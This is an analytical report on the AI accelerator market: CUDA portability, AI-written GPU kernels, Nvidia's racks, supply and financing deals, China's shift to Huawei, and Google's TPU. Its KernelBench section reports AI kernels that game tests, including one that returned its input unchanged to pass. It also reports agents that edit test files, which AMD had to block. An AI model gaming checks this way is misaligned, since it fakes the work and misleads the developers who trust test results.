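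Other tools translate the compiled program, so the user doesn't need the source code. This is possible because GPUs resemble one another. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) identifies ten design features shared by GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, and traces them to physics. For instance, fetching an instruction takes 10 to 100 times as much energy as one arithmetic operation, so every maker has groups of threads carry out the same instruction together. *HetGPU* (2025), one such research system, ran arithmetic-heavy kernels less than 10% slower than native code, after a delay of 10 to 200 milliseconds the first time each kernel ran. An older translator, ZLUDA, gives uneven results because some low-level CUDA operations have no direct AMD equivalent. Translated programs also keep the choices programmers made for Nvidia chips. Nvidia's licence forbids translating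 the output of its CUDA tools for other makers' hardware. These tools don't help with TPUs, which are built too differently from GPUs.

Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a Python-like language for writing kernels. Programmers specify operations on blocks of numbers, and the compiler divides each block among threads. The same source compiles for Nvidia and AMD chips, but the best block size differs, so someone still has to tune it. *InCoder-32B* (2026) notes that Triton is used in vLLM, one of the main open programs for serving models. A Stanford group took a similar approach with HipKittens, which keeps operations on blocks separate from the code that maps them to each chip. Its attention kernels take about 500 lines and on average beat all of AMD's own versions, according to Hazy Research's *Climbing out of the CUDA moat* (2025). That comparison mainly shows how much speed AMD's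 software had left unused.

XLA, a Google compiler, hides most kernels from developers. It takes the whole calculation as a graph, merges operations and generates code for a TPU or a GPU. Google's JAX framework was built around XLA, so a JAX model can move between TPUs and GPUs with few changes unless it includes hand-written kernels. But most developers use PyTorch, which was awkward to run on TPUs for years. In The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier*, Google engineering lead Lee Howes admitted that access through PyTorch "has always been difficult".

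Google's remedy is TorchTPU, which Basile, Ko and colleagues announced in April in *TorchTPU* (2026). It adds the TPU to PyTorch's table of devices, so developers can run one operation at a time while debugging and then compile the whole model through XLA. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, vLLM can run its existing PyTorch code this way. Merging operations on the fly makes the uncompiled mode 50% to more than 100% faster, according to daily.dev's *TorchTPU*, a summary of Google's post. The figure is Google's own and compares two modes on the same TPU. According to a May note on PyTorch's website, TorchTPU will replace the older TPU software once TorchTPU is public.

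None of these routes suits every program. Physicists have tried portable programming for longer than most. *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection* (2026), a joint study by four US national laboratories, found that each of the main portability systems does some tasks well and others badly. A team needs expertise in these systems to choose one that fits its code.

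### Kernels written by AI

Language models can now write kernels, and this could undermine CUDA more than any portable language. The standard test is KernelBench, which has 250 tasks at three levels: single operations, short chains of operations, and whole models. The AI system receives a PyTorch program and must produce a faster one. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares several specialized systems on the middle level, and Zhang and colleagues tested seven general models on the full set with stricter rules. The table also includes a result on AMD hardware from GEAK, an AI agent that AMD describes in *GEAK V3*. Shan and colleagues took that figure from GEAK's logs.

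| System | Chip | Baseline | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1 | A100 | PyTorch, uncompiled | 3.55 times (mean) |
| CUDA-L1 | H100 | PyTorch, uncompiled | 6.64 times (mean) |
| KernelBlaster | H100 | PyTorch, uncompiled | 10.2 times (mean), 2.6 times (geometric mean) |
| QiMeng-Kernel | H100 | PyTorch, uncompiled | 1.28 times (mean) |
| GPT-5.5, usual rules | H200 | PyTorch, tensor cores off for 32-bit numbers | 1.43 times (geometric mean) |
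| GPT-5.5, strict rules | H200 | PyTorch, tensor cores on | 0.88 times (geometric mean) |
| GEAK, one rewritten operation | MI355X | the existing serving software | about 1.22 times for the whole system |

The reported speed-ups depend more on the baseline and the type of average than on the choice of AI system. KernelBlaster's mean is four times its geometric mean, so a few enormous speed-ups must account for much of it. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports gains of roughly 400 to nearly 2,000 times over a PyTorch reference, which reflect the slowness of the reference more than the quality of the kernels. GPT-5.5's apparent 43% gain became a 12% loss after Zhang and colleagues turned on the tensor cores and tested the kernels with unfamiliar inputs. One of its kernels, meant to replace negative numbers with zero, had seemed 374 times as fast as PyTorch.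 It only returned its input unchanged, which passed because the test contained no negative numbers.

Zhang and colleagues' result is a low estimate of what AI can do now, because newer models have come out since they ran their tests in May 2026. They also gave each model five separate attempts at a task with no feedback between them, whereas an agent can measure a kernel, find the slow part and try again. Even so, GPT-5.5 wrote at least one correct kernel for 96% to 99% of the tasks, depending on the level. For a team moving to a new chip, correct kernels may matter more than beating cuBLAS, because they give the team a working system that it can then speed up.

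All of the KernelBench results in the table come from Nvidia GPUs, so they show AI adding to Nvidia's software. The best evidence of AI helping a buyer leave Nvidia comes from Anthropic. In July its head of compute, Tom Brown, told an AMD conference that one engineer had left Claude running over a weekend to set up an Anthropic model on the MI355X. The Chinese journalist 李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, presented this as the complete job of adapting and tuning. Anthropic made a narrower claim in its November investor presentation, as 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports. Claude Mythos Preview needed about three days, instead of the usual 6 to 12 months, and wrote or ported nearly all the kernels. But a footnote limited the claim to one model and to prompt processing, the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, so it did not cover training or the rest of inference.

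Cutting even part of the job from months to days is still a huge change. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, concludes that CUDA matters less if AI can write the low-level code that ties models to Nvidia. Anthropic was selling shares and had an interest in making Claude look capable, but it has backed the claim with a plan to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next chips. SemiAnalysis had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Shan and colleagues say that a team of two and a half engineers used agents to get new models running on AMD hardware within a day of release, which would have been impossible three to six months earlier.

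Agents cheat on tests, so AMD had to stop GEAK from editing the test files. Each agent also needs GPUs to try out its code, and AMD has less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia reserves for internal development, by Shan and colleagues' estimate. This shortage now limits how fast AMD's software improves. One of Nvidia's vice presidents told Business Insider that Nvidia also uses agents to develop and test CUDA, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026).

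Shan and colleagues argue that Nvidia's software lead now lies in inference across many servers. Operators increasingly run prompt processing and text generation on separate machines and spread a model's experts over many GPUs. Spreading DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts over 64 GPUs instead of 8 cuts the number on each GPU from 32 to 4, which frees memory for more users. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the output per GPU when a later DeepSeek model's experts are spread this way. Open software for Nvidia chips has combined the two methods since early 2024, and AMD's first public version came in January 2026. On AMD's chips, the combination now works for some models and fails for others. Agents can help here too, but they need a whole cluster to test on.

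### Who is locked in

CUDA is often said to lock in small buyers but hardly affect the few companies that buy most of the chips. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose moving software to a rival chip takes 30 engineers a year at $500,000 each, or $15 million, and the rival chip does the same work for 20% less. The move pays for itself within a year only if the buyer spends more than $75 million a year on chips. A company that spends $10 billion a year saves $2 billion, more than 100 times the cost of the move. A start-up that spends $2 million a year saves $400,000 and would need more than 37 years to recover the cost. If AI agents that write kernels cut the cost of the move to $500,000, the threshold falls to $2.5 million. This would change the decision mainly for medium-sized buyers, since the largest could already afford to move.

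Large buyers' behavior roughly matches the arithmetic. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and it used AMD's MI355X before AMD announced the larger agreement. But money does not remove every obstacle. According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X of 2023 because of unreliable memory and poor software, and skipped the next two chips before returning for the MI455X.

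Cloud companies also rent chips to thousands of customers, who bring their own software. Amazon's internal documents described CUDA as a main barrier to adoption of its chips, according to a Business Insider report summarized by 凤凰网科技. Amazon can move its own models to its Trainium chips, but it can't rewrite its customers' code. Small customers' dependence on CUDA therefore influences which chips the largest buyers order, at least for the capacity they rent out.

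Small customers also differ a lot in how easily they can switch. A company that runs a popular open model through vLLM has no kernels of its own and can often switch by installing another version of vLLM. Switching is harder for groups that wrote their own CUDA code and employ no kernel specialists. *Accelerating Garfield++ with CUDA* (2025) describes a particle-detector simulation that physicists moved to GPUs, but the GPU version runs only on Nvidia's. According to the paper, a portability library could fix this, though one part of the code relies on a CUDA-specific library and would need particular care.

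The open-source program llama.cpp runs language models on people's own computers and supports 17 types of hardware. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, classified the 7,681 code changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. About 800 of these were to the part for CUDA, compared with about 420 for Apple's chips, 280 for Intel's and 130 for Huawei's.

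Nvidia's engineers wrote some of those 800, but the project's core team and other contributors wrote most of them. The most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology acting in a personal capacity. Nvidia tuned cuDNN itself, but outsiders do much of this work on llama.cpp without pay from Nvidia, presumably because so many users own Nvidia cards. About 24% of downloads of llama.cpp's ready-made versions are for CUDA, compared with 5.5% for AMD.

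This lets Nvidia keep its position with little effort, but it also helps rivals. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads mostly contribute thin layers that replace each CUDA call with the company's own equivalent, so their chips benefit from other people's work on the CUDA version. Nvidia now makes about half of the changes to the part for Vulkan, an open standard that works on any maker's GPU, and one of its additions works only on Nvidia hardware. Lee and colleagues warn that the number of changes measures effort rather than use, and software for home computers may be a poor guide to data centres, where most of the money is.

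### China's forced move

China is the closest thing to a test of what happens when large buyers have to leave Nvidia regardless of cost. The United States barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022 and later restricted several weaker versions. In 2025 Chinese regulators told technology companies to stop buying some of the chips Nvidia could still sell. China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

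The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, which uses a software platform called CANN instead of CUDA. The much smaller Cambricon increased its revenue more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025, to about 2.9 billion yuan ($400 million). Both companies had DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model running on their chips the day it was released that September. DeepSeek had published kernels for the model in TileLang, a portable language similar to Triton, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since said that TileLang and coding agents make AI software easier to develop.

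Inference has moved to other chips more easily than training. Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are starto power training runs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The clearest training successes are Huawei's own. In 2025 its engineers trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 Ascend chips and reported using about half of the chips' peak speed, compared with the 38% to 43% Meta had reported for its largest Llama 3 model on H100s. This shows that the chip's own designers can train a large model on it efficiently, but not that Huawei's software is better than Nvidia's, because slower chips are easier to keep busy. Huawei got only about 30% with a larger mixture-of-experts model, which needs more communication between chips. Zhipu, an independent developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator,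 GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia for training while keeping Ascend for inference. DeepSeek's engineers are known for their low-level work on Nvidia GPUs, so lack of skill probably wasn't the reason. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

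Buyers who switch to another chip also use more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profiles a data centre in Inner Mongolia that provides 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 125 kilowatts and counts as about 180 H100-equivalents, or 0.7 kilowatts each. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. That three-to-one ratio is close to the difference in peak speed and does not include any loss from worse software and networking.

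The gap in production is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces roughly 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028 Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for an overall lead of about 100 times. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

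The 2026 gap is much wider than the 16-fold difference in capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025, probably because Huawei was then still using stockpiled foreign memory. Even if poor software wasted half of what Huawei's chips could do, that would only double a gap of about 200 times, so most of the gap is due to hardware. AMD, Google and Amazon can buy the memory and manufacturing that Huawei lacks, so China's shortage is a poor guide to their prospects. China's experience with software is more relevant. Within about three years, Chinese companies got inference running widely on non-Nvidia chips, but training remained difficult for almost everyone except the chips' own designer.

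## Nvidia's complete systems, supply contracts and investments

Buyers whose software would run on any chip still have reasons to order from Nvidia. The company sells whole racks of connected GPUs, releases a faster generation every year and has reserved memory and factory output years ahead. It also uses its own credit to help customers pay. Some of these advantages would become expensive for Nvidia if demand for AI computing fell.

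### Seventy-two GPUs in one rack

Nvidia's main product since late 2024 has been the NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVLink, which connected eight GPUs in Nvidia's first AI server, now connects all 72. In the Blackwell version, each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, and each switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU. Data therefore passes through only one switch between any two GPUs. More than 5,000 copper cables carry the traffic. Copper works at this speed only over a metre or two, so Nvidia has to pack the GPUs tightly, and the heat they give off makes liquid cooling necessary.

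A GPU can read another GPU's memory directly over these links, so the rack behaves in some ways like a single GPU with more than 13 terabytes of memory. Software still has to split the model among the 72 chips, but it can use smaller pieces than before because sending data between chips takes little time. A model with a trillion one-byte weights doesn't fit in an eight-GPU H100 server, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. It takes up less than a tenth of an NVL72's memory, leaving the rest for data from users' conversations.

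Fast links matter most for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts in each of 58 layers, as a list of 7,168 numbers. If each number takes one byte on the way to the experts and two on the way back, the traffic comes to about 10 megabytes per token (8 × 7,168 × 3 × 58 bytes). A GPU that serves 200 users at once has to transfer about 2 gigabytes to give each of them one token. At NVLink's 900 gigabytes a second, this takes roughly 2 milliseconds. Over a 400-gigabit network link, the usual connection between H100 servers, it takes 40 milliseconds, which would limit each user to 25 tokens a second even if the arithmetic took no time. Engineers can reduce the delay by calculating while data moves, or by keeping more of the traffic inside one server, but an 18-fold difference in speed is hard to offset completely.

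Buyers choosing between racks compare more than GPU speed. Speed is still important, but networking, memory, power and cooling increasingly determine how much useful work an installation does (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). A challenger therefore needs a good network and a reliable rack as well as a good chip. AMD designed its first comparable rack for the MI455X.

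Nvidia also offers NVLink to designers of custom chips through a programme called NVLink Fusion. In the latest quarter it extended a partnership with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek to connect such chips to Nvidia's racks, according to the company statement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. A customer that replaced Nvidia's GPUs with its own chips might still buy Nvidia's switches and processors.

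### Vera Rubin and the yearly cycle

The newest generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in the quarter to October 2026. Each rack again holds 36 processors, called Vera, and 72 GPUs, called Rubin. The table gives the figures Nvidia has announced for each GPU.

| Per GPU | Blackwell (GB200 NVL72) | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed, inference | 10,000 trillion operations a second | 50,000 trillion | 5 times |
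| Memory | 186 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 1.5 times |
| Memory speed | 8 terabytes a second | 22 terabytes a second | 2.8 times |
| NVLink speed, both directions | 1.8 terabytes a second | 3.6 terabytes a second | 2 times |

Memory speed usually limits text generation, so a single user should see a gain closer to 2.8 times than five. For training, Nvidia cites a peak speed only 3.5 times higher. The company has also advertised a cost per token as low as a tenth of Blackwell's. Some large models may achieve this at some response speeds, but Nvidia chose the conditions for the comparison.

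Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. That is nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia calls it the fastest product launch in its history, but Blackwood notes that it gave no shipment count or average price. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers put the racks into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks needed. Blackwell was easy to beat because a design flaw had delayed the chip and early racks overheated. Vera Rubin also keeps much of the earlier rack's layout. Google and Microsoft, which both design their own accelerators, were among the first to run it.

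Nvidia used to release a new generation of chips about every two years: the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. It now releases a new or upgraded product every year, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Vera Rubin in 2026, Vera Rubin Ultra due in 2027 and Feynman due in 2028. A new accelerator typically takes two to three years from first design to volume production, so a rival that sets out in 2026 to beat Vera Rubin will probably have to compete with Feynman by the time its chip is ready.

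Nvidia's fast release cycle also has drawbacks. Customers' existing GPUs lose value sooner, which makes lenders more cautious about accepting them as collateral. A serious delay would leave Nvidia selling an old product against rivals' new ones.

### Supply reserved years ahead

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. These are mostly promises to buy, and only some involve payment in advance.

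Memory is the largest part of the $279 billion in supply commitments, which came mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원*). The memory figure in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* would be 57% of that total. The rest covers items such as processor wafers from TSMC, advanced packaging, and substrates, the small layered boards that connect a finished chip to the rest of the machine.

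Nvidia buys substrate capacity in advance. It announced in November that the Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus will expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to reach full capacity by the third quarter of 2028. Kinsus can build with less risk because it has a buyer, and Nvidia gets output that nobody else can order. A rival that wanted the same amount would have to outbid Nvidia at another supplier or pay for its own expansion and wait nearly two years.

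Nvidia's supply contracts limit how fast a rival can respond when a customer suddenly wants more chips, which is when the rival would have the best chance of gaining share. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* goes further and argues that this strategy effectively denies rivals enough production capacity. That seems too strong, because Google obtained TPUs in very large numbers in the third quarter of 2026, and some of the capacity that Nvidia has reserved would not exist without its orders.

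Nvidia risks having to buy parts it can't use. The goods it sold in the latest quarter cost about $29 billion to produce, so at that rate $390 billion would cover more than three years. If costs grow by 75% a year, as management expects revenue to in the fiscal year to January 2028, it would cover a little under two. Colette Kress, the finance chief and now also interim chief executive, says some agreements run to the end of the decade. Long contracts add to the risk because Nvidia releases new products every year, and memory made for one generation may not suit the next.

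Nvidia faced a smaller version of this problem in April 2025, when new US export rules stopped sales of the H20 to China and it took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase obligations. According to its annual reports, some supply agreements allow it to cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders, which would reduce the harm from a fall in demand. Tom's Hardware reported that even Huang had apparently begun to question whether the buying was sustainable before he left.

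### Where the revenue comes from

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion, or 93%, from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion. The amounts and growth rates in the table come from secwatch.observer's summary, and the figures for the earlier year are calculated from them.

| Customers | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Growth |
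|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | about $35 billion | $60.1 billion | about 71% |
| Other data-centre customers | about $16 billion | $47.5 billion | 195% |
| Everything else | about $6 billion | $8.2 billion | 42% |

The share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from hyperscalers, as the company defines them, fell from about 69% a year earlier to 56% in the latest quarter. More than half of the company's growth therefore came from smaller cloud firms, industrial companies and other businesses. Few of these could afford to design their own chips, so Nvidia now depends somewhat less on the customers most able to replace it.

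Kress estimates that the major frontier labs will contribute about 15% of data-centre revenue in 2026, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). If so, halving the labs' purchases would cut Nvidia's current data-centre sales by less than a tenth. The loss would matter more later if the labs kept growing faster than other buyers. It is unclear how the estimate treats labs that use Nvidia chips through a cloud company.

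Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Over 13 weeks, the forecast would be about $121 billion, only 4% more than the quarter before, although Nvidia often exceeds its forecasts.

### Paying for customers' data centres

Many of Nvidia's faster-growing customers are neoclouds, companies that borrow heavily to buy its chips and rent out the computing power. Nvidia buys shares in them, promises to rent capacity they can't sell and guarantees some of their leases. In September 2025, for example, it agreed to buy unsold capacity from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

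Dina (2026) reports in *Huang*, an article for The Next Web, that by July 2026 Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds and other large customers. Up to $164.5 billion of this was guarantees and other commitments for new data centres, and more than $7 billion was direct investment in cloud firms. Nvidia also held $99 billion in shares of companies that buy its chips. The figures come from The Information's analysis of company filings, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, which compares Nvidia to a central bank for these customers.

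Nvidia's largest guarantee supports a campus in Ohio for OpenAI. In July, Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee, along with $350 billion in financing for chips, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). By August it had reduced the guarantee to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The final limit is $105 billion. In exchange, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the campus, according to *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026).

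The guarantee covers leases for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. A Blackwell rack uses about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so that is enough power for 6 million H100-equivalents, equal to 30% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. The guarantee matters for market share because, while it lasts, rivals cannot compete for any of the capacity it covers, however good their chips are.

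Nvidia's investments in its customers don't stop them from using rival chips. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which kept using Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips and later made a large agreement with AMD. Nvidia has also bought a stake in Intel, an old rival.

Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia's money or credit can return to it as revenue. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a cloud firm that spends it all on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $1 billion of sales, and the chips cost it about $250 million to produce at its current gross margin. If the cloud firm then fails, Nvidia's shares in it become worthless. Nvidia has lost $250 million if nobody else would have bought the chips, but has given up the full $1 billion if another customer would have paid cash for them. The arrangement therefore costs Nvidia least when demand is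 weak, which is also when reported sales are the least reliable guide to what customers would buy with their own money.

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The US Federal Reserve's November report says that GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as loan collateral, and often invest in the borrowers too, according to the Chinese outlet 第一财经. The report concludes that a downturn could hurt these companies far more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. It also found about $3 trillion of AI commitments that large technology companies do not record as debt, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026).

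Nvidia says its exposure is smaller than it looks. The most it could owe under the guarantees outstanding on 25 October was $118 billion, including the $105 billion for OpenAI, and EconoTimes reports that it had not been required to pay anything under them. The obligations build up gradually as construction proceeds. Kress told analysts that the OpenAI guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. She also said Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help.

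The $60 billion a quarter from hyperscalers is good evidence that most demand is not circular, because these companies have large incomes of their own. But they too have begun to borrow heavily. The other $47.5 billion is harder to judge. In October the Australian neocloud Firmus abandoned a stock market listing that would have valued it at about $30 billion, because it couldn't attract enough global investors. Nvidia, already a shareholder, was then discussing a further investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Dina. If such investments become common, Nvidia will increasingly finance customers that other investors have turned down.

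### Groq and Hugging Face

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that makes chips for inference, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and much of its senior staff. Ross had helped design Google's first TPU. The reported price was $20 billion, almost three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Groq remained a separate company, and the licence is not exclusive.

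Groq's chips avoid the memory delay that slows text generation on GPUs by keeping the model's weights in memory on the processor itself. On Groq's first chip, this memory delivers about 80 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for an H100. But that chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 gigabytes of weights needs more than 300 of them. The design therefore suits customers who will pay extra for very fast answers. In March 2026 Nvidia presented a rack of 256 Groq-based chips to work alongside Vera Rubin, whose GPUs provide the large memory that Groq's chips lack. Fast inference was one of the more promising openings for start-ups, and Nvidia can now offer it as an addition to its own racks.

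Nvidia also agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers download open AI models. In its November results, Nvidia still described the purchase as an agreement. In TechPowerUp's copy of the statement, Nvidia says the aim is to make AI "more open, capable and accessible" but gives no price.

Hugging Face's software may matter more to Nvidia's rivals than its website does. The company maintains tools that help run popular models on chips from AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, and since February 2026 it has employed the core team of llama.cpp. Nvidia would gain influence over work that makes its competitors' chips easier to use, but it would have little reason to remove that support openly, since the code is open source and others could copy it. A more gradual risk is that new models would work well on Nvidia's chips some weeks before they work well on others.

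### Competition investigations

In December 2024, China's market regulator began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the conditions the regulator set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020. One condition barred Nvidia from forcing customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated China's anti-monopoly law and said it would investigate further. Fines under that law can reach 10% of a company's annual sales.

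French officials searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, and the country's competition authority later expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA. News organizations reported in 2024 that the U.S. Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia penalized customers who also bought rivals' chips. Nvidia denied having received a subpoena and said that it wins on merit. None of these inquiries had led to a fine or a lawsuit by the end of 2025.

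The more recent deals raise new questions for regulators. They can document an exclusive supply promise made in return for a $105 billion guarantee more easily than a general suspicion of pressure on customers. The Groq agreement drew attention because a non-exclusive licence does not normally go through merger review, even when most of the senior staff move with the technology.

### Huang's departure

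Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director in November 2026. Kress became interim chief executive. The latest quarter ended before Huang left, so its results can't reflect his departure, but a few days after he left, management raised its forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year to January 2028 from 70% to about 75%. Kress also said that customers and suppliers fully supported the company. Kerravala concludes that Nvidia can carry out its existing plans without Huang but has yet to show who will set later ones.

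There is no sign so far of cancelled orders or delayed products. Nvidia's financing could change sooner than its chips, because Kress had resisted some of Huang's larger deals and cut the OpenAI guarantee herself, according to Technopolis News. Nvidia has already set its product plans through 2028, so weaker design choices might not affect sales until 2029 or later.

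## Google's TPU: from internal chip to product sold to others

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the largest alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. It provided about a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025, more than Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's chips combined. At first, outsiders could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. Since late 2025 Google has also sold them for use in customers' own data centres, and Anthropic has committed to several gigawatts of TPU capacity.

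### Why Google built its own chip

Google discussed putting special chips in its data centres as early as 2006, but decided against them because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare servers at almost no cost. Google reconsidered in 2013, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). It had begun to use neural networks for speech recognition, and it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size.

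Google wanted an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, while it kept buying GPUs for training. To save time, its engineers designed the TPU as a card that plugs into an existing server and receives instructions from it. They took 15 months to get from first design to working chips in Google's data centres, finishing in 2015.

### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

Reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying it. A systolic array saves energy by reading each number once and passing it along a grid of small arithmetic cells.

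Suppose a grid of four cells multiplies each of two inputs, (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix of weights with 5 and 6 in its top row and 7 and 8 in its bottom row. Each cell first loads the weight at its position in the matrix. At every step, a cell multiplies its weight by the number arriving from the left and adds the running total from above. It then passes the number to the right and the new total down. The top row receives the first number of each input (1, then 3). The bottom row receives the second number (2, then 4) one step later, so that each number arrives with the running total for the same input.

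| Step | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The bottom row outputs the answers, (19, 22) for the first input and (43, 50) for the second. The grid did eight multiplications but read each of the four input numbers only once.

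The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so it used each input number 256 times per read. When the grid was full, each of the 65,536 cells did one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 700 million cycles a second, the chip did about 92 trillion operations a second.

The drawback is that part of the grid sits idle when a matrix doesn't fill it. In an example from Jouppi and colleagues, a 256-by-256 grid processes a 600-by-600 matrix in nine passes, taking 18 microseconds. A 512-by-512 grid would need only four passes, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. Nvidia's tensor cores work on much smaller blocks, so they waste less capacity on matrices that don't divide evenly, but they need more instructions and data movement for the same arithmetic.

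### The 2017 comparison with Nvidia's K80

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google was using in the same data centres. They ran six of Google's neural networks, which represented 95% of its inference work. Two were simple fully connected networks (61% of the work), two were recurrent networks for sequences such as sentences (29%), and two were image networks (5%). The table shows speed per chip.

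| Network | K80 relative to Haswell | TPU relative to Haswell | TPU relative to K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected 1 | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 |
| Fully connected 2 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 |
| Recurrent 1 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Recurrent 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Image 1 | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Image 2 | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 |
| Mean, weighted by use | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

Much of the TPU's lead over Nvidia's K80 came from a limit on response time. The developers of the first network required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. The K80 could meet this limit only with batches of 16 requests, which limited it to about 13,500 requests a second, 37% of its maximum. The TPU met it with batches of 200 and handled 225,000 requests a second.

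Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so the paper used work per watt as a stand-in for cost. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server, which suggests Google met its tenfold target.

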